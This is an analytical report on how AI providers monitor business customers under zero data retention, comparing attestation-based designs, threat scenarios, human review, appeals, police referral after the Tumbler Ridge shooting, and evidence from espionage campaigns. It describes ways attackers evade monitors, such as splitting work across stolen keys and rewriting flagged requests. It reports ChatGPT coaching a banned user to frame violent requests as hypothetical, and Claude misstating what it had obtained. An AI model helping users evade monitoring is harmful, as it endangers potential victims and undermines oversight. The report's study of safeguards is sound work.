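Two techniques could make such a promise easier to check. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access to customers' data. The August preview mentions neither technique, so customers should not assume that Private Safety Processing uses either one.

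Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to work on readable data, which an administrator of the machine could copy. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a section of memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Programs inside the protected section can read the data, but the machine's operating system and administrators can access only the encrypted version.

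The customer also needs to know which program is inside. Remote attestation provides hardware-backed evidence of this, in roughly four steps:

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program as it loads. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, so changing even one line of the program produces a different hash.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. It also signs a random number that the customer has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
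3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of programs that the customer has approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the key service sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory.

The program can then scan the conversations and send out a category and severity. If an engineer had altered the program to copy prompts as well, its hash would not match and the customer's key service would withhold the key.

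Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is trustworthy. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. The hash also has to cover the classifier's weights and written policy, because they determine what the software looks for. A provider may not want to publish them, since attackers could use them to practise evading the monitor. An outside auditor could inspect them in confidence, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor as well as the chip's manufacturer.

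Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Every update changes the hash, so the customer has to approve the new version before it can read anything. If attackers find a way around the monitor, a bank that takes two weeks to approve new software would have to choose between a weak monitor and an unapproved one. Tetali also lists appeals and incidents, presumably because that is when a person most needs to see the content.

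Metz reported in November that OpenAI had also started an alpha test of private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. It is meant to protect new requests even from an intruder in OpenAI's servers, which ordinary ZDR cannot do. The filters and probes that check each request would presumably have to run inside the protected area with the model, which would make it harder for OpenAI's engineers to work out why one had failed.

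### The arrangements compared

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped Anthropic design EFS. According to the centre's president, quoted by Help Net Security, they wanted to settle questions such as who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. The table compares the 30-day rule and each new design on similar questions. Its EFS column assumes the customer has turned on all three options.

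| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the model | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The provider by default | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns | Its reviewers can read flagged conversations | That a case exists, with some metadata | The category and severity of an alert |
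| Who reviews an alert | A small group of approved staff at the provider | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Who pays for storage | The provider, presumably | The customer | Not stated in the preview |

On Amazon Bedrock, the reviewers under the 30-day rule work for Amazon, and AWS says it does not share the stored conversations with the companies that made the models.

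### A stolen key

A thief might steal a bank's API key and use it to plan break-ins at other companies. Each request would look ordinary, but together the requests would differ from the bank's usual work.

Both new designs suit this case well. The bank wants to catch the thief, and its staff can check whether anyone there was working on the project and can cancel the key immediately. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic might recognise the attack sooner, having seen others like it, but would have to ask the bank whether the work was legitimate.

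The main weakness is delay. If the software scanned once a day, a thief would have about 12 hours on average before the first scan, and detection would take longer if the early requests were too few to show a pattern. Real-time checks on each request would continue between scans.

A thief who had also broken into the bank's cloud account could delete the stored conversations or intercept the alerts. The bank should keep the credentials for its monitoring storage separate from those its applications use, and prevent anyone from deleting records before the 30 days are over. The provider's alert also helps, because the thief cannot delete it through the bank's account.

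Comparing activity between customers may be harder. Pogorelec discusses an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Suppose such an attacker stole keys from five companies and used each for a fifth of the work. If every scan covered only one company's storage, no scan would include the whole operation. A provider that stored all five companies' conversations could compare them. A provider using EFS or Private Safety Processing might have only five weak alerts with similar categories, or none.

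### A malicious employee

An employee of the bank uses Claude over several weeks to prepare a theft of customer records, and splits the work into harmless-looking questions.

The employer is again a victim, and large companies already monitor their staff for this kind of risk. Anthropic says its customers wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. The bank can compare a Safety Case with information Anthropic doesn't have, such as the employee's job, building access and recent downloads.

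If the alert goes to a security team that includes the employee, he could close his own case as a false alarm. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring two people to close a serious case and by sending a copy of each alert to a separate department, such as internal audit. The provider knows that the case exists, so it can also ask why the bank closed one within minutes, but it could not tell whether the explanation was true.

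### A customer that is the attacker

If a criminal group sets up a company, obtains a ZDR agreement and uses the model to develop attacks, the group itself receives the alert about its misuse and can report back that nothing is wrong.

The alert may even help the group. A Safety Case identifies the transcripts that the software flagged as suspicious, so the group could rewrite those requests and try again. This is risky because each failed attempt would also alert the provider, but a patient group could learn a good deal from a few alerts.

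The 30-day rule works much better in this case because an authorised reviewer at the provider can read the flagged conversations. With the new designs, the provider has to decide from categories, severities and counts, which can still be informative. If honest customers average one false alarm a month and the alarms are independent, the chance that an honest customer gets ten or more in a month is about 1 in 9 million, so ten alarms would be strong evidence of misuse.

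In practice, false alarms are not independent. A security firm that studies malware might cause ten in a week, and a criminal group would probably claim to be such a firm. The provider would have to know its customers well enough to judge that claim, so checks before approval matter more than they did when reviewers could read the content.

OpenAI's preview covers this case more explicitly than Anthropic's announcement does. OpenAI says it can use a signal to decide on enforcement, and a customer that wants to appeal can send evidence. A real attacker would have to send incriminating conversations, forge innocent ones or give up the appeal. To detect a forgery, OpenAI would need to check that the submitted text matches what its software scanned. It could, for example, keep a hash of each conversation, which would reveal any alteration without storing the conversation itself.

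### A false alarm

A team at a drug company asks a long series of questions about how toxins enter cells, and the monitoring software flags the pattern as possible work on a biological weapon.

With EFS, a colleague who understands the project can review the case, and nobody outside the company has to read about an unannounced drug. This is the strongest argument for letting customers review their own alerts. A reviewer at the provider would know less about the work and might reach the wrong conclusion.

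OpenAI's design offers the same advantage as long as OpenAI does not act on the signal. If OpenAI restricts the account, the customer can appeal, but may have to disclose the research to regain access. The customer could send a summary or remove the sensitive parts, but OpenAI would then have less reason to believe the appeal. The designs therefore protect a customer's privacy best when alerts are accurate or when the provider is slow to restrict accounts.

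A filter that raises false alarms also becomes harder to correct. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology filter after the filter blocked too many harmless questions. A provider that cannot see the conversations that triggered false alarms has to rely on customers to describe what went wrong. Some will, because they want fewer interruptions, but a drug company cannot easily explain a mistake about secret research without revealing some of that research.

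### What customers have to take on trust

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the general subjects they monitor for but not the criteria they use. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a window its software analyses. The beta requires 30 days of storage, though a scan need not cover all 30 days at once. Without knowing the length of the window, a customer cannot work out how slowly an attacker would have to proceed to escape notice.

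Anthropic says customers worried about whether its automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. It replies that customers control how the data is reviewed. This only partly addresses the concern, because customers can decide who reads an alert but not what triggers one, and they can't find out what the software missed. There is a reasonable case for keeping exact thresholds secret, since attackers would use them. Sharing error rates from a realistic test would help customers more than sharing the thresholds, and would reveal much less to attackers.

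The privacy promises are also hard to verify. The customer's access log records when the monitoring software read data, but not what the software did with the data afterwards. Customers still have more evidence than an ordinary ZDR agreement gave them, since they hold the storage, the keys and the log. Many of them seem satisfied. Wells Fargo, for example, says that it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, but Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Their support shows that the design meets big companies' requirements, but it doesn't show whether the design catches attackers.

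Even a short signal can reveal something about a customer. If OpenAI used six categories and four levels of severity, each of the 24 possible signals would carry less than 5 bits of information (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6), far too little to contain a prompt. But a "biological, high severity" alert about a food company could suggest a contamination scare, especially if several arrived on the same day. OpenAI responds that the signals are narrowly defined and similar to those its existing safety systems produce.

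A greater risk is that someone could change what the classifier detects. If it were altered to detect discussion of a merger, a single yes or no could be worth a lot of money to a trader. Encryption keys and limits on the size of a signal would not prevent this, but attestation could if the customer or its auditor had checked the classifier and its policy.

Critics can also object that the customers are judging themselves. This is a serious weakness when the customer is a criminal, but it is mostly an advantage when a key is stolen or an employee is malicious, because an honest customer knows more and has strong reason to act. The providers' main answer is that they receive a signal too. Approving customers before they join also helps, although a criminal could take over an honest company's account after approval.

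### ZDR while customers waited

Between the September announcement and the beta, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable models with ordinary ZDR, mainly for their own internal applications. It extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2 in November. Real-time classifiers continued to run, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. AWS planned to end it on Amazon Bedrock on December 31, 2026.

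So for several months, some customers used these models without the monitoring Anthropic had considered important enough to risk its business for. Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies using the models internally posed little danger. It may also have felt unable to keep them waiting. Both could be true, and the first would suggest that the June rule covered more customers than necessary.

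Neither the September announcement nor *Covered Models* reports whether misuse rose among these customers. Because Anthropic keeps classifier results under ZDR, it could compare these customers' real-time flags with those of similar customers whose conversations it stored. That would show whether one group attempted more obvious misuse, but it would miss attacks that can be detected only by comparing stored conversations, since Anthropic had none from the ZDR customers.

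## Acting on an alert

When a monitor flags a request, the provider can do anything from recording the flag to calling the police. Stronger responses need better evidence because they do more damage when the user is innocent.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | A score above a low threshold | A record that may later count against the user |
| Warn the user | A likely breach of the rules | Annoyance, or a user who avoids a permitted subject |
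| Refuse the request | One suspicious request | A lost answer, or an agent that stops halfway through a job |
| Use a weaker model | One suspicious request, on less evidence than a refusal | A worse answer |
| Limit the account | Repeated flags, or one very serious one | Days without some models, perhaps for many people |
| Suspend the account | A breach that a person has normally confirmed | Loss of the service and of any work that depends on it |
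| Tell the customer | A pattern that the customer can check | An employee under unfair suspicion |
| Tell the authorities | A credible risk to someone's life, or a legal duty to report | A police visit, and possibly a lasting police record |

The order is approximate. Telling a bank that someone has stolen its key does less harm than suspending the bank's account, and a provider may need to do both. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and earlier violations as factors in how the company responds.

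A provider can reasonably refuse some requests that are probably harmless, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because a mistaken refusal deprives the user of only one answer. Closing accounts on the same evidence would not be reasonable. If 1% of flags are correct and each user has one flag, closing every flagged account would remove 99 innocent users for each guilty one.

Providers look for repeated misuse when making decisions about whole accounts. Microsoft gives a customer a higher abuse score when harmful content is frequent or severe, or when repeated jailbreak attempts suggest that the user intends to break the rules.

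### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI monitors customers' traffic for suspicious activity as an extra check on API models that it classes as High or Critical in cyber capability. If the activity passes certain unpublished thresholds, the company may temporarily withdraw access to those models. Further requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends", so the restriction apparently lasts seven days.

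The number of people who lose access depends on whether the customer labels each request with a safety identifier, a code that shows which of its users sent it. Suppose a company's coding assistant, built on OpenAI's API, has 2,000 users, and one of them starts looking for ways into other people's servers. If the requests include identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole company.

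The identifier could be a random code, so OpenAI would not need to know the user's name. However, the system relies on the customer being honest, because a criminal customer could attach a new identifier to every request, and no identifier would collect enough flags to prompt action. OpenAI could still limit the whole organisation in that case. If a user opens several accounts with the coding company, only that company is likely to notice that they belong to the same person.

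### Why zero retention leads to more blocked requests

OpenAI applies the same thresholds and restrictions to customers with zero data retention, but it also blocks individual requests from them that look suspicious. This extra step makes sense because OpenAI cannot review a request after letting it through.

If the provider stores conversations, it can answer an ambiguous question about remote-access software and later have someone read that question alongside the user's next few requests. Answering the first question does little harm if the provider can still stop the user's project.

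Under the rule for setting thresholds, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should block requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If later review of stored conversations would prevent 90% of the harm from a miss, a miss is only 100 times as bad, and the threshold rises to about 1%. The provider should therefore answer a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful if it stores the customer's conversations, but block the same request if the customer has ZDR, so ZDR customers would get more false alarms from the same classifier.

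Developers' software has to handle the errors returned when a request is blocked, which can arrive halfway through a streamed answer. For example, an agent should not run a script that was cut off partway. It also should not resend a blocked request automatically, because a dozen retries could turn one false alarm into many flags and push the account over a threshold.

### What human reviewers add

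OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how people review flagged ChatGPT conversations. A trained reviewer reads the flagged content and the surrounding conversation, and considers the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, confirm a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI bans the user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

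The main reason to have a person review an alert is to read the flagged message in context. A novelist and a would-be attacker may write the same sentence about a shotgun, and the surrounding messages often show which of them wrote it.

Reviewers also see a lot of private material, much of it from innocent people. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and makes them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. Anthropic logs every access by its reviewers, but a log deters misuse only if somebody else reads it, so a buyer should ask who reads the log and how often.

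Review takes more staff than people tend to expect. If a monitor raises 200 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes, the work comes to

200 × 15 ÷ 60 = 50 reviewer-hours a day

Handling the alerts takes 50 hours of work a day, which requires just over six people working eight hours each without a break. Alerts also arrive at weekends, so a week's work is 350 hours. That requires nearly nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, training or second opinions.

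A team that is slightly too small falls further behind every day. Five reviewers on duty can handle 160 of the 200 daily alerts, leaving 40 for later. If they always take the oldest first, an alert that arrives after four months will wait 30 days. By then, a provider with a 30-day retention window will have deleted the unflagged messages around it, and the reviewer must judge the flagged one without them. Taking the most severe alerts first avoids this for the worst cases, but the team may never reach the low-scoring ones. Those could include parts of a project that an attacker has deliberately split up.

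Even a fully staffed team can mishandle alerts. If 1% of alerts are correct, reviewers dismiss 99 false ones for every real one, and they may start to dismiss real ones out of habit. Reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training environments, and OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack. A provider could check for this problem by adding invented alerts to the queue and counting how many its reviewers dismiss.

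Monitoring also requires a plan for when no reviewer is available. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope and pause risky or ambiguous ones for human review. If review is unavailable, the agent should not proceed.

Careful human review would be impractical for some decisions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would occupy nearly 2,000 people every day. Software presumably makes most of these decisions. Some need little judgement. For example, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a reason for a ban.

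### Appeals when the provider has no conversation to read

Successful appeals probably reveal only a small share of mistaken bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports that the company received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans. That is about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. The true error rate could be much higher, because an innocent user may find it easier to switch to a competitor than to appeal.

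An appeal is harder to judge when the customer has ZDR, because the provider normally does not have the text of the prompts and responses. It may still have classifier results, the times and volumes of requests, and what it learned about the customer before approval. OpenAI's appeals process allows the company to consider additional information from the user, and a ZDR customer's appeal depends mostly on that information. The customer therefore needs its own record of prompts and responses, with times and safety identifiers. A customer that has switched off its own logs for privacy will have very little to send.

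The provider then has to decide whether the record is genuine. If it kept the classifier's original score, it could run the same version of the classifier on the submitted text and compare the scores. A matching score would suggest that the text is real. If a request that supposedly triggered a severe alert now scored close to zero, the customer might have edited it. A matching score is weaker evidence than a match with a stored hash of the conversation, since a skilled forger might produce harmless text with the right score.

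A law firm or drug company may be unable to send the provider the real conversation that triggered a false alarm. It could instead send a made-up prompt that triggers the same alarm, which would show the fault without revealing a client's affairs. An outside expert bound to secrecy could also read the original and report to the provider.

The speed of an appeal matters as much as its fairness. An appeal that takes a week comes too late to lift a seven-day restriction, so customers who depend on a model should try to get a response time into the contract. Under Anthropic's newer system, the customer's own staff review a Safety Case first, which should settle some mistakes before anyone needs to appeal.

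### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) put the number of wounded at 27. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and had not told the police.

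This was a consumer account, so reviewers could read the conversations. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that people then considered banning it and referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it for violating OpenAI's rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

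CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it tries not to over-enforce its rules because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, after the shooting.

Some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes unproven claims in the victims' lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief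 strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the executive blamed in the lawsuits was not involved.

The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not catch her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories. He reported that when she told ChatGPT about the ban, it explained why her content had been flagged and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. He also reported that it later refused to describe an attack on a college campus, then did so when she added the word "hypothetically".

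If this is accurate, the model helped her avoid the monitor, and better human review of the first account would not have corrected that. OpenAI did not answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later allegation that ChatGPT also advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

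British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though they were later returned. Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI would have given the police grounds to act again or changed nothing.

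To prevent an attack, the monitor has to detect the dangerous user, reviewers have to recognise the danger, the company has to report it, the police have to act, and their action has to work. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). In this case, the monitor worked and the reviewers understood enough to ban the account, but OpenAI did not refer the user to the police, and the ban was easy to get around.

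### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, had relaxed its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds for flagging violence.

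Solomon said that OpenAI would re-examine earlier flags under its new criteria and report any that met them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI could re-examine only cases whose content it still had.

Outsiders have had limited success in checking OpenAI's account of events. Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to the company's protocols by April and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, including details of the chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar,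 and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits and has obvious reasons to be careful with evidence, but as a result the public knows about the conversations mainly from journalists.

### Should providers report users to the police?

The argument for reporting is that a reviewer who reads a credible plan to kill people may be the only person who can stop it. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity" in comments The Straits Times published, though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult. A ban alone can make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor the user, who may still have the plan.

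OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material far more often than threats of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases of violent users a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. US law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material, but the company sets its own standard for referring violent users. An illegal image is also itself evidence of a crime, unlike most violent fantasies.

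Looser criteria would produce more false reports. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the users a company refers to the police would otherwise carry out an attack, and that the police stop half of those attacks. The company would then refer 2,000 users for each attack prevented, and 1,998 of them would never have attacked anyone. The police would visit many of them because of something they wrote in private, and a visit could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

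TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* gives several experts' reasons to expect mistakes. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist or a scientist from someone planning a crime, and that a credible threat shows only in behaviour over several sessions. This is a good reason not to report users automatically, but also a reason to keep conversations long enough for a person to compare them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says AI companies lack the training and licence that therapists have to assess threats. She also warns that biased monitors could flag members of minority groups more often.

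Fear of being reported may also keep people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it seems safer than telling a person. If they stop writing to it, the chatbot can't suggest a crisis line and the monitor has nothing to detect. Al-Sibai reported that users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats to the police, but their anger doesn't measure how many people changed what they wrote. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, warned that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

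Courts may decide part of the dispute. In November, OpenAI argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, thinks such a duty is hard to establish under current law. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, so the disagreement is largely about whether it must do so and who decides which risks qualify.

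Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies regulate themselves because the people who examine their safety systems also profit from them. The B.C. government (2026) wants national standards with clear reporting thresholds. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, notes that rules restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do once it detects alarming behaviour. It also describes reported talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

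A narrow legal duty to refer cases for outside assessment seems better than leaving the decision to each company. The duty could apply once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and found a serious risk to someone's life, even if the user has not named a date or a victim. Specialists outside the company could then decide whether to involve the police. There would still be false reports, but automated flags would not go straight to the police, and users could know the rule in advance.

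Such a duty would work less well for business customers with ZDR, since the provider normally has no conversation for a reviewer to read. The customer would have to make the report, using its own logs and its knowledge of the user.

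## Judging whether monitoring reduces real incidents

Monitoring costs money, interrupts harmless work and often requires customers to give up some privacy. In return, customers want fewer attacks and fewer cases of agents exceeding their authority. Most of the evidence providers publish measures other things, such as how many accounts they have closed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing the rate of real incidents among customers who have a monitor and similar customers who don't. Anthropic's comparison of coding sessions in auto mode with those under manual approval comes closest, but users chose their own mode, so the groups may already have differed.

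Laboratory tests avoid this problem because testers can run the same attacks with a filter on and off. In Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, far fewer attempts succeeded with the filters on, and the filters clearly caused most of that difference. But these tests start with an attack, so they can't show how many people attack the model in ordinary use, what they do after a refusal, or whether an answer would have led to harm.

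A case history can show that a monitor caught a real attacker, which a laboratory test can't. But a provider can describe only the attackers it found, and it chooses which of those to write about.

Counts of banned accounts are the easiest evidence to find and the least useful for estimating an effect.

### Why a count of detections is not an effect

If N attackers use a model and the provider catches a share r of them, then

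detections = N × r

A provider that catches 1,000 attackers may have missed 250 or 99,000. If the count doubles the next year, there may be twice as many attackers, or the monitor may have become twice as good. If the count falls, attackers may have given up or learned to avoid detection.

Even a provider that knew both N and r would not know how many attacks it had prevented. That also depends on s, the share of caught attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, and d, the share of those who succeed anyway with a new account or another model:

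attacks prevented = N × r × s × (1 − d)

Suppose a provider catches 800 of 1,000 attackers. If 80 of those 800 would have succeeded had they not been caught, and 40 of the 80 succeed anyway by other means, the provider has prevented 40 attacks, but its published count would be 800.

Account ban totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic, for example, banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Some of the increase may reflect more misuse, but it may also reflect more users, more bulk sign-ups or better detection of accounts from unsupported countries, and the total doesn't separate these causes.

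The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. In another case, a single account supported a Russian propaganda operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. A count of bans would give the Bangladesh operation 29 times as much weight as the Russian one.

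| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 11.4 million bans, first half of 2026 | Closed accounts, including some closed because of the user's location | How many people, how serious, how many missed |
| Anthropic: 1,700 bans reversed, second half of 2025 | Successful appeals | Innocent users who did not appeal or whose appeals failed |
| OpenAI: 126,597 reports, first half of 2026 | Reports of apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house | Material that nobody detected |
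| OpenAI: 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to press reports | Violent users referred to the police | Dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer |

The companies compile their own enforcement totals. The clearing house could confirm how many reports it received from OpenAI, but it could not count the images that OpenAI's classifier missed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

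Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The operators had pretended to be security workers doing authorised tests, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This supports comparing requests over time, although Anthropic doesn't say which monitor flagged the activity or how many requests it took.

By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken data. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying victims where appropriate. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed.

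The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but it's much less clear how many break-ins they prevented, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Claude itself hindered the attackers by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The bans also may not have ended the break-ins that had already succeeded. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

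Zero data retention would have made this case harder to detect and investigate. The group sent several requests a second at its peak, and a provider can count requests without storing their content. But a company that runs many agents may legitimately send requests just as fast. Without stored conversations, Anthropic would also have had great difficulty identifying and warning the victims. A warning can limit the damage even after a break-in.

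### The operation against about 50 organisations

The September report describes a larger operation by a group Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several governments. Some of their automated research continued while they were away.

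| | GTG-1002 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report | November 2025 | September 2026 |
| Targets | About 30 | Roughly 50 |
| How Anthropic noticed | Sustained activity triggered detection | Not stated |
| How long it had run | Not stated | Not stated, but one part ran for about a month or more |
| What had already succeeded | A handful of break-ins | Access to data or systems at three named kinds of organisation, and the discovery of unknown software flaws |
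| What Anthropic stopped | Use of the banned accounts | Use of the banned accounts |

The three successes were serious. The group took student records from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The report also says that the group's hands-on work was only against victims in China, but doesn't explain how the Southeast Asian agency fits with that. The automated tools may have obtained the agency's data, but an outsider can't tell.

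The lower success rate in the later case, three out of 50 compared with a handful out of 30, is not evidence that the monitoring improved. The groups chose different targets, and the three successes may be only the ones Anthropic decided to describe. After the earlier case, the company had improved its cyber classifiers and begun to build a system to detect autonomous attacks sooner. Readers can't judge whether those changes helped because Anthropic doesn't report how soon it caught either group.

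The report is more informative about some campaigns that ran on stolen API keys. One French-speaking activist used such keys for a month and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Members of a criminal network spent roughly three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one victim. These cases suggest that 7 days of retained data would often not cover a whole campaign. They can't show that 30 days is enough, because a provider that compares only 30 days of traffic is more likely to miss slower attackers and so leave them out of its report.

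Some of the cases began outside the company. Researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped Anthropic off to the account in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of methods used in another espionage operation from the report. This outside work makes it more likely that the operations happened as Anthropic describes them, but it does not show how many similar operations Anthropic missed.

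Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, which have Anthropic's strictest filters and its 30-day retention rule. This is weak evidence that stricter monitoring works, because one would expect much the same result if the safeguards had no effect. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months and never had access to Mythos. Attackers may also have preferred models that were cheaper or refused less often.

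### What the risk reports add

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies mostly on the models' abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the likelihood of an attack, rather than on direct evidence of whether monitoring reduces real incidents. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's detailed review, points out that cyber attacks are not among the report's core threats. The report therefore contains less about the kind of misuse for which Anthropic has the most real cases.

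Anthropic rates the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible. Real attacks are so rare that incident rates could hardly confirm that rating. According to thezvi, Anthropic's report treats 1 in 50 as a high estimate of the chance, per decade, that a well-resourced group develops and releases an exceptionally dangerous new weapon, and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. He thinks even the high estimate may be too low. If it is right, and a filter removes the risk completely, a decade without an attack would be certain with the filter and 98% likely without it. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the filter works, and laboratory tests will have to remain the main evidence for these weapons.

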